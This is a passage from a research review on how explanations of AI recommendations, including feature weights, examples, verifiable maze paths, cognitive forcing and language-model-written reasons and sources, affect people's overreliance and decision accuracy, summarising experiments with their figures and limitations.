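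Examples helped people predict the model's answer. In another part of the experiment, participants guessed its answer from the explanation alone. When the model was wrong and its examples all came from the species it had chosen, people who saw examples guessed correctly 34 percentage points more often than people who saw highlighting. Casolin and colleagues acknowledge that this may not mean participants understood the model. If the model mistakes one bird for another and shows two pictures of the wrong species, a participant can work out its answer by matching the pictures, without knowing why the model chose them. When the birds in those pictures closely resemble the one in the photograph, they also look like good evidence for the wrong answer.

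Other studies comparing examples with feature weights disagree. Casolin and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin in which feature-based explanations helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, while examples didn't. They also cite one by Humer and colleagues in which examples helped people spot wrong advice and feature weights had no significant effect. The tasks, models and measures differed, so it is hard to tell from this evidence which style is generally better.

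### Information about the model itself

People might do better if they knew more about the model as a whole. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) tested this in *Misplaced Trust* with short videos about how the model worked, what data it had learned from, how accurate it was on similar cases, and what probabilities or counts it had produced for the case on screen. The 175 participants told similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and judged which of two photographs showed a larger crowd. Each person answered some questions without a recommendation, some with one, and some with a recommendation and videos that were either optional or compulsory.

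When shown recommendations, participants accepted 90.5% of the correct ones and 71.3% of the wrong ones. On animal questions the model got wrong, they answered correctly 58% of the time when its answer was hidden, but only 22% of the time when they could see it. Making participants watch the videos significantly increased agreement with the model on the crowd questions, by 8 percentage points. The 3.7-point increase on the animal questions was not significant. The videos didn't improve accuracy on questions the model got wrong.

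The experiment probably makes people look more gullible than they were. The models were right between 72% and 93% of the time on their usual test images, but the researchers chose questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong. Participants couldn't learn this from feedback, because they got none during the test questions. Someone who gets 59% of animal questions right alone and hears in a video that the model gets 80% right has a good reason to follow it.

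In one set of wrong animal recommendations, though, there was a visible warning, because the model had given both animals very low and nearly equal probabilities. People still accepted 72% of these recommendations. After watching the video that showed the probabilities, participants with stronger mathematical skills tended to reject more of them, while those with weaker skills tended to accept more. Few of these differences were significant, and people had chosen whether to watch some of the videos. Still, the pattern is plausible, since people need to know how to interpret a low probability to recognize it as a warning.

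### How accuracy can rise without better judgment

Loan officers who agree with a model equally often can differ widely in accuracy, but the possible range narrows as they override it less. If the model is right about 80 applications in 100, an officer who overrides it 10 times gets between 70 and 90 decisions right, while one who overrides it once gets either 79 or 81 right. Jakubik and colleagues use this kind of range to show that as people accept more recommendations, their accuracy approaches the model's. This helps people who were doing worse than the model, even if their judgment hasn't improved, and hurts people who were doing better.

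It follows from the accuracy formula for two-answer tasks that the change in accuracy is:

share of right recommendations × rise in their acceptance − share of wrong recommendations × rise in their acceptance

Suppose the officer accepts 70% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. She gets 56 decisions right by accepting right recommendations and 10 by rejecting wrong ones, for a total of 66. If convincing-looking explanations raise both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, she gets 64 + 8 = 72 right. Her accuracy rises by six points, although she distinguishes right from wrong recommendations no better than before. With this model, her acceptance of wrong recommendations could rise by almost four times as many points as her acceptance of right ones, and her accuracy would still improve.

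In Lai and Tan's hotel-review study, which Jakubik and colleagues cite, people followed the model more often when they saw explanations, even ones with random content. Because the model was far more accurate than its users, following it more often would have raised their accuracy whether or not the explanations were informative. The result also fits the idea that people treat an explanation as a sign that the model is competent, since random content couldn't have helped them check its recommendations.

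Accuracy hardly changed in the loan pilot for the same reason. Acceptance of right recommendations was about 4 points higher with predicted outcomes than with no explanation, and acceptance of wrong ones was about 9 points higher. Right recommendations were twice as common as wrong ones, so the two changes almost cancelled out. A researcher measuring only accuracy would have concluded that predicted outcomes made no difference.

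If a bank only wants fewer bad loans, it still benefits when an officer becomes more accurate by accepting more of the model's recommendations. But it could benefit more by following the model every time, which in the officer's case would give 80 right decisions. If the bank employs her to catch the model's mistakes, explanations that lead her to accept more of those mistakes make her worse at that job.

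### Pooling the experiments

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people performed better with explained recommendations than when working alone, but found no effect of adding explanations to recommendations. Alufaisan and colleagues saw the same pattern on the income task. Both results suggest that people benefit more from the recommendation than from the explanation.

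*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers human-AI collaboration more broadly, pooling 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the people or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so they didn't reach complementarity. But people did better on average with AI than without it, by about 0.64 standard deviations.

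When people were better than the AI, they did better still with its help, but when the AI was better, adding people made its results worse. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. Explanations from the AI did not significantly change the size of the gain or loss.

These averages cover many kinds of explanation and many tasks, so they don't rule out benefits in particular cases. An explanation that makes a recommendation easy to check may help where a list of feature weights doesn't. Most of the studies behind the averages predate explanations written by language models. But later experiments with older kinds of explanation, such as the bird study, give little reason to expect different results for those older kinds.

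### What explanations do to beliefs

An explanation can also change people's beliefs about the task, and they may carry those beliefs into decisions they make without a model's help. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, studied this in an investment game with 607 online participants. An investor received 10 units of money and could keep them or hand them to a borrower. The investor got 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay, and the investor saw ten facts about each, such as how patient, agreeable or competitive they were.

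Participants made 10 decisions alone, then 20 with a model's prediction, then the original 10 again without it. During the middle stage, half of them also saw LIME explanations, coloured bars showing how much each trait counted for or against repayment. The model's predictions were correct for 69.8% of the borrowers, according to the working-paper version by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021).

| Share of decisions that were right | Before | With the model | Afterwards, alone |
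|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

People who saw explanations did worse than people who saw only predictions, and worse than they had at the start. This time they relied too little on the model. The explanations showed that competitiveness counted heavily against repayment, which participants already tended to believe. Participants gave competitiveness so much weight that they often ignored the model's overall prediction, even though it already took competitiveness into account.

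The effect was strongest for the most competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that one of them would repay, people who saw explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% of the time for people who saw only the prediction. Judging by the accuracy figures, the model was right about nearly all of these borrowers, so nearly every refusal was a mistake. Both groups guessed that the model was right about 71% of the time, so the people who saw explanations hadn't lost confidence in it.

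The explanations showed that agreeableness, the trait participants had relied on most, hardly mattered. Participants gave it less weight while the explanations were on the screen, but relied on it as before once they were gone. They continued to give more weight to competitiveness and patience, where the explanations had confirmed what they thought. People who had seen only predictions showed no significant lasting change in how they weighted any trait.

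Bauer and colleagues then tested this difference more directly with 153 people from the German property industry. The participants estimated apartment prices in Frankfurt and Cologne, and said how much a balcony, the city, and the local share of Green Party voters each raised or lowered the price. One group had no help, another saw a model's price predictions, and a third saw both the predictions and SHAP values in euros for the three factors. Afterwards, everyone stated their beliefs again.

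The researchers treated a person's final belief as a mixture:

final belief = *a* × earlier belief + (1 − *a*) × explanation

The quantity 1 − *a* is the weight of advice, applied to a belief about one fact instead of to a final answer. Seeing explanations raised it by about 0.25, while predictions without explanations hardly changed beliefs. For example, an agent who thought a balcony added €200 per square metre, and saw the model's estimate of €600, would move to about €300.

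When agents were confident in a belief, they gave an explanation that confirmed it a weight of about 0.45 and one that contradicted it a weight of about 0.15. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both had the same sign, such as a positive effect of a balcony on price. When agents were unsure of a belief, the difference in weight was much smaller and not statistically significant.

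Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because someone who updated beliefs by the rules of probability would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with those beliefs. That is true if the person knows how reliable the explanation is, but the agents didn't. An agent with good reason to think that balconies raise prices also has some reason to doubt a model that treats them as a drawback, so part of the difference may be sensible. The investment game gives stronger evidence of harm, because the extra confidence in an existing belief led to worse decisions.

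The agents also applied what they had learned where it might not hold. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the model associated a high share of Green voters with higher prices. At the end of the study, everyone valued an apartment without a model in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. For a district with few Green voters, agents who had seen explanations gave an average price of €3,140, compared with €5,141 from those who had seen only predictions. For a district with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 and €4,600, though this difference was only weakly significant. The agents who had seen explanations were not significantly closer to the actual prices.

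## When do explanations reduce overreliance?

Explanations reduce overreliance when they make a wrong recommendation much easier to recognise. The clearest evidence comes from the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, who chose a task where people can check an explanation by looking at it.

Each maze had one starting point and four exits, and participants had to work out which exit they could reach. A simulated AI recommended an exit, using answers the researchers had prepared. Some participants also saw the path it had supposedly taken. This path led to the exit when the recommendation was right and went through a wall when it was wrong.

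The AI was right exactly 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests got 83.5% of mazes right, so following the AI blindly had no advantage except saving effort. Participants earned a flat $4 for about 20 minutes of work. Someone guessing at random would have agreed with a wrong recommendation 25% of the time.

### Small, medium and large mazes

Study 1 had 340 online participants. Half saw only the recommendation, and half also saw the path highlighted on the maze. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard). In each half, 85 people did both easy and medium mazes, and the other 85 did only hard ones.

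Everyone practised first, alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. They got no feedback during the test, and the researchers never told them how accurate the AI was. People given easy or medium mazes did 30, and the AI's recommendation was wrong for six of them. People given hard mazes did 15.

| Maze | Reduction in overreliance from highlighting | 95% credible interval |
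|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.16 | −2.17 to 1.68, sign reversed |
| Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The interval for easy mazes is −1.68 to 2.17 when the difference is taken in the same direction as in the other two rows. A credible interval is a range that very probably contains the true value. The size of the figures suggests they are differences in log-odds. If so, the 1.74 for hard mazes means the odds of accepting a wrong recommendation were about 5.7 times as high without the highlighted path. Someone who would accept half of the wrong recommendations without the path would accept about 15% with it.

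People who saw only recommendations overrelied on the AI far more in medium mazes than in easy ones, as the cost-benefit account predicts. Highlighting clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction in the medium mazes too, and suggest that these weren't hard enough for one to appear. People also got more of the hard mazes right with highlighting, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

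They predicted no difference in the easy mazes and count that prediction as successful. But the interval for easy mazes is wider than the one for medium mazes and includes large effects in both directions, so it is weak evidence that highlighting made no difference. The results also don't establish that the benefit grows with maze size, since the intervals for medium and hard mazes overlap. The benefit in hard mazes is better supported, because a later experiment with bonuses found it again in 114 new participants.

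### The same path in words

In Study 2, 170 new participants got the path as written directions, which take more effort to check. The researchers compared these participants with the 170 people from Study 1 who had seen the path highlighted.

People given written directions had about five times the odds of overrelying in both medium and hard mazes (an estimated log-odds difference of 1.63). An unplanned comparison found no difference in overreliance between written directions and no explanation at any maze size.

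This is better evidence about effort than Study 1, because both groups received the same path. It also counts against the idea that people take any explanation as a sign of competence, because written directions did not lead people to accept more wrong recommendations than no explanation did. However, the researchers recruited the written-directions group separately instead of assigning people to the two formats at random, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the result.

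Study 3 explored how far overreliance could fall in hard mazes by comparing 255 people from the first two studies with 31 new participants. For 16 of the new participants, the AI's highlighted path stopped when it hit a wall. They overrelied less than people who saw no explanation and people who saw written directions, but not clearly less than people who saw the ordinary highlighting. For the other 15, the path continued beyond the wall but turned blue, and none of them accepted a wrong recommendation.

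That 0% comes from 45 decisions, with 15 people each seeing three wrong recommendations. If one person in six were inclined to accept wrong recommendations despite the blue path, a group of 15 would still contain no such person about 6% of the time. In practice, a system that can colour its path blue after an illegal step has already detected its own mistake, so its designers could have it withhold the recommendation. The result shows that people reject answers they know to be wrong, but it is weak evidence about models that can't detect their own errors.

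### What a maze path proves

A legal path to an exit proves that the recommendation is right. In these experiments, a path through a wall always meant a wrong answer, and participants could learn this during practice. Such a path isn't strict proof of an error, though, because a different path might lead to the same exit.

Feature weights are much weaker evidence that a prediction is right, because a loan applicant with several missed payments may still repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used "perfect" explanations, and that methods such as SHAP don't necessarily show whether a prediction is right.

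The researchers had first tried a more realistic task in two earlier studies. People answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs, and the explanation highlighted the model's answer in the text. The researchers saw no large effect, so they stopped both studies early and didn't report the figures. They suspect that even five paragraphs were easy to search. Among people who had the long passages without highlighting, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other said they had skimmed, scanned or searched.

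This is a plausible reason for the disappointing results, and it fits the cost-benefit account. But the researchers proposed it after seeing those results, then switched to a task where highlighting would save more work. The maze experiments therefore support the claim in the paper's title that explanations can reduce overreliance, but they don't show how often ordinary tasks meet the necessary conditions.

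### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify whether the recommendation is correct. It matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes the model's calculation. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct an argument for it afterwards, and that argument can still be a good way to check the answer.

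They compare mazes to a class of computer science problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a solution may mean trying a huge number of combinations, but checking one only requires looking once at each link. Similarly, finding a way through a maze may involve many dead ends, while checking a highlighted path only means following it to the end.

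If people could perfectly distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones, they would accept the right ones and solve the remaining cases themselves. Using the earlier symbols for the accuracy of the model and the person:

final accuracy = P_AI + (1 − P_AI) × P_H

Fok and Weld illustrate this with a model that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82% with its help, and someone who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%. Even a poor model can therefore produce complementarity, though people would spend most of their checking time on wrong answers. The formula assumes that people do as well on the cases the model gets wrong as on the others. If people and the model tend to get the same cases wrong, the gain is smaller.

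Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let people verify the answer. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source that gives Albert Einstein's birthplace as Ulm is enough to verify where he was born, but highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to verify that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Feature-based explanations can sometimes expose an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. First, the explanation for a wrong answer is often believable. Second, a right answer may be based on a bad reason, and a person who notices this may reject the answer. Even if she doesn't, she still has to solve the case herself.

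For evidence, they sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the answer. People and models achieved complementarity in all five tasks where it did: quiz questions, questions about Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. People and models achieved it in only three of the other 24 tasks. In those three, recommendations with confidence scores worked too, so the explanations may have added nothing.

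The split is perfect, but Fok and Weld did the classifying themselves, knowing the results. The five successful tasks also differ from the others in ways besides how easily people could check the answers. The abandoned Wikipedia studies suggest that a verifiable explanation may do little if people can already check the answer easily. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation must make checking easier. They predict that if people had to find the nearest of three exits, showing only a path to the recommended exit would hardly help, but showing the shortest paths to all three would.

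Complementarity is also a demanding standard. An explanation can reduce overreliance without producing complementarity, as feature weights seem to have done in the Wang and Yin study that Casolin and colleagues cite.

Some recommendations are impossible to verify at the time of the decision. Two loan applicants may have identical files, yet one may repay while the other defaults. Fok and Weld think it makes little sense to say that accepting the same recommendation was appropriate for one applicant and inappropriate for the other. They would judge reliance by whether people follow the model when it is more likely to be right than they are, given what they know, and follow their own judgment otherwise. By that standard, an explanation could help a loan officer by improving her estimate of the odds, even if it doesn't let her verify the recommendation.

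Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, allow for this kind of benefit. They start from an ideal reasoner who uses all available information perfectly. Let *R* be the best expected payoff this reasoner can achieve with a given set of information. If the explanation comes entirely from the case and the recommendation, then:

*R*(case, recommendation, explanation) = *R*(case, recommendation)

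An explanation adds nothing for a perfect reasoner, who could already have worked it out from the case. For example, a perfect maze solver would gain nothing from a highlighted path. Explanations can therefore help only because real people don't extract everything useful from the case themselves.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman distinguish what an explanation alone reveals about the right answer from what a person must still learn from the case. They illustrate this with a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy, using hospital data that includes chest X-rays. An ideal reasoner using all the information would score about 0.12 higher than one with no information about the patient, an improvement of roughly a quarter. Showing similar examples revealed more on its own than LIME or SHAP did, but all of these explanations provided much less than the full gain.

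None of these explanations alone would let a doctor verify a recommendation. One might still help by drawing her attention to part of an X-ray she had overlooked, and the paper formally describes how explanations that reveal little on their own can help people who reason imperfectly. So verification is probably not the only way an explanation can help. But most explanations that don't allow verification have done little to improve decisions so far, so Fok and Weld's rule remains a useful guide to what is likely to work.

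### Making people think first

A verifiable explanation makes an AI recommendation easier to check. Cognitive forcing makes people stop and think, whatever the explanation contains. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or pause to reconsider a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of presenting AI recommendations. In the first, people saw the recommendation and explanation only if they clicked a button. In the second, they had to answer before seeing them and could then revise their answer. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds to see them.

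The 199 online participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and estimated how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. When it was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrate, so participants could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

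The table shows how well people identified the ingredient when the AI was wrong. The middle column combines two designs that showed the explanation immediately, one of which also showed a confidence score when the AI was uncertain.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the wrong recommendation | n/a | 64% | 48% |
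| Made a different mistake | n/a | 27% | 26% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, and its three versions didn't differ significantly. But people with forcing still did much worse than people with no AI, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from the wrong recommendations. When the researchers counted both the ingredient and its replacement, overreliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without, not a significant difference.

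Forcing also seems to have made people reject more correct recommendations. Across all meals, they identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. A rough estimate from these averages puts their accuracy when the AI was right at about 67% with forcing and 72% without. Correct recommendations were three times as common as wrong ones, so even a small loss of accuracy on them would cancel most of the gain on wrong ones.

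Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but neither difference was significant. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes the most effective designs as often frustrating or cumbersome for users, a somewhat stronger claim than these average ratings support.

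The dislike was clearer among people who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They trusted the forcing designs significantly less and liked them less, although they also seemed to benefit more. Their overreliance was 57% with forcing and 77% without. For people with lower scores, it was 37% and 50%, but that difference was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

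A recent test on a more realistic task was less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording, while the other half had to give their own answer first. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but its accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% on the next three sets of ten.

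Answering first didn't improve accuracy overall. On the last ten recordings, where every recommendation was wrong, people who answered first accepted 48% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 35% for people who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of those who answered first hadn't become significantly less accurate over the experiment, so the AI's answers were leading them to abandon correct ones. But they had become less confident in their initial answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves more than the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable.

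Each group had just 24 people, so the surprising result on the last ten recordings needs replication. Those recordings also came with mismatched pictures of the sound, which may have confused people. But *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work with a similar result, in which cognitive forcing may have made people more inclined to follow a machine uncritically.

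The results may differ because the heart-sound AI gave only a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal". Participants could replay the recording, but the AI gave no reasons that they could check. In the meal experiment, participants could compare the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph. Fok and Weld suggest that verifiable explanations may make cognitive forcing more effective, because people who have stopped to think can then check the answer with less effort. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this explains the results. A better test would use the same task and vary both the cognitive forcing and how easily people can check the explanation.

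## What do explanations written by language models do to reliance?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to write text, and it usually gives reasons with its answers, even unasked. A loan officer might read that an applicant's income fell by a third when she changed jobs in March, and that she already spends half of it on debt. Feature weights for the same application would show only that income and debt counted against her, and by how much.

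Written reasons are easier to read than LIME's feature weights but reveal less about the model, because the weights come from testing the model's behaviour. A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes its answer, one word or part of a word at a time, following patterns in its training text. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, therefore treat such reasons as plausible stories that fit the answer rather than a record of how the model reached it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect the model's computation, from plausible ones, which make sense to the reader.

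Many users don't distinguish a language model's explanation of an answer from the process that produced it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Nine took its explanations as more or less accurate accounts of how it had arrived at its answers. The three who rejected this idea most firmly all knew a lot about language models.

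Fok and Weld argue that an unfaithful reason can still be useful if the reader can check it. The officer can look in the file to see whether the applicant's income fell in March, regardless of how the model arrived at its recommendation. If the model had written that "the overall profile calls for caution", she would have nothing to look up and could only judge whether the phrase was convincing. Checkable reasons give the reader a chance to catch a mistake, but they aren't always safe, because a model can list true facts and leave out those that count against its recommendation.

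A language model can also write reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. For their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to justify the right answer to each of 12 factual questions, then the wrong answer, and it produced a fluent paragraph every time. Participants rated the justifications for right answers 5.52 on average and those for wrong answers 5.51, on a seven-point scale. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

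### Fact-checking with an early ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on these explanations. Eighty online workers, in five groups of 16, judged whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group had no help, another saw ten Wikipedia passages that a search program had found, and a third saw a verdict and a short explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages. The verdicts were right 78% of the time.

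| Help | Accuracy on all claims | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | n/a |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

People with explanations were about as accurate as people with passages and took less than half the time. But they accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts, and on those claims they would have done better with no help. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they seem to have seldom noticed a problem. Many said the explanations convinced them by quoting the passages, even when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong. This group couldn't see the passages, so they had no way to check.

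The other two groups were used to test possible remedies. One saw the passages along with the explanation, and the other saw two explanations, one for the claim and one against it. Both groups accepted wrong explanations less often than people who saw a single explanation, but neither did better than people who saw only the passages.

Showing people arguments for and against a claim can help them notice when one argument is weak. For example, one true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The model's argument against it counted proposed missions as visits and cited Neptune's 14 moons as a contradiction. A careful reader would spot both mistakes. However, people who saw both arguments didn't see a verdict from the model, so some of the reduction in overreliance may come from removing the recommendation.

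### Adding sources

Kim and colleagues separated the effect of explanations from that of links to sources. For each of eight difficult factual questions, their 308 online participants read an answer from an AI called "Theta" and then gave their own. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with GPT-4o and made half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

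| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the paper's accuracy figures for right and wrong answers. In the top row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test could answer, so the wrong answers tended to sound more likely.

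Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and the paper reports no significant difference between the two increases. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.002). Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was right and had no sources, 71.4% wanted to ask one without an explanation and 28.2% with one.

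Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source, and participants clicked at least one in only 26% of the cases where they had links. Everyone earned a flat $3.75, so clicking brought no extra money. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no links. People who clicked may have been more careful anyway, since clicking was voluntary, and they were still wrong most of the time.

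Links can also persuade people who don't open them. Several participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they lacked sources. The links in this experiment were all real and led to mostly accurate pages. Invented or irrelevant links might lead people to accept more wrong answers, just as fluent explanations do.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, more than two-thirds of South America's population was said to live in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, 83.3% of those with a consistent one, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A visible contradiction seems to cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation, and may make people slightly more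 cautious than no explanation would. The evidence is limited, though, because the contradictions occurred in only three questions, which people may have found easier for other reasons.

### Length and stated confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the probability that each was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assign to possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities.

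The researchers measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the models' information about which answers were doubtful did not reach them.

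Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, the long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. On some questions, participants saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were most confident after the long explanations and least confident after the single sentence. They scored 0.54 at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations and 0.57 with the sentence alone, and the evidence favoured no real difference.

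The wording also strongly affected people's estimates, which were lowest when an answer began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". The researchers varied this wording independently of the model's actual confidence, then looked only at the cases where the two happened to match, to simulate a model that expresses doubt when its confidence is low. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

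But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and when they overrode the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give a person a better one, though it helps if they can look it up, ask an expert or leave the question open.

### Evidence next to the recommendation

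If people rarely follow links, designers can put the evidence on the same screen. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 208 online participants. Each participant saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a verdict from the language model Qwen2.5-14B, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two documents that opened with a click. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

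One group saw no further explanation, another saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of what made the model more or less certain, such as a conflict between the two documents.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

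The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the model's verdicts. All three distinguished right from wrong verdicts much better than the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and all but three people opened some evidence. People who saw explanations opened fewer documents but didn't accept significantly more wrong verdicts. Perhaps the explanations, which referred to the documents, helped them find the important parts faster. That would fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make checking easier.

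The evidence may not explain all of this. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. Participants could also reject a verdict by choosing more research, without having to do any or give another answer, which made rejection easier than in most experiments. The study was large enough to detect only fairly big differences between the groups, so it could have missed a slight increase in overreliance caused by the reasons for the verdict.

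Even evidence can persuade people for poor reasons. In one study, researchers hid the names of the sources, and some participants treated documents as more credible because they contained statistics.

The 0.425 correlation between trust and reliance comes from this experiment, but the paper also reports negative correlations within each of the three groups. These results are hard to reconcile because neither trust nor reliance differed significantly between the groups, so one set of figures probably has the wrong sign.

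### Judgments with no answer to look up

Facts are easier to check than opinions. Lane and colleagues compared the two in a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. They recruited 72 experts and 156 community screeners to do the first round of selection on 48 real proposals for improving health equity. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail a proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

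The screeners used objective criteria, which they could settle from facts, and subjective ones, which called for personal judgment. When GPT-4 gave written reasons, they followed it 12 percentage points more often on the subjective criteria, with no significant difference on the objective ones. Experts and non-experts responded alike. The reasons probably had more effect on the subjective criteria because screeners could check a factual reason against the proposal but had nothing to check an opinion against.

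Mouse-click records are consistent with this. Screeners who clicked more on GPT-4's recommendations to fail a proposal on objective grounds were more likely to override them, particularly when they saw reasons. The extra clicking may not have led them to disagree, since screeners who already disagreed might have looked for facts to justify their view.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, analysed 3,002 decisions. Screeners made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with written reasons. The reasons made screeners follow the AI more but didn't improve their decisions further. There was also some evidence that the reasons led screeners to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential. Rejecting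 a strong proposal is a serious error in a first round because it usually won't be reviewed again, whereas a weak proposal that passes will be.

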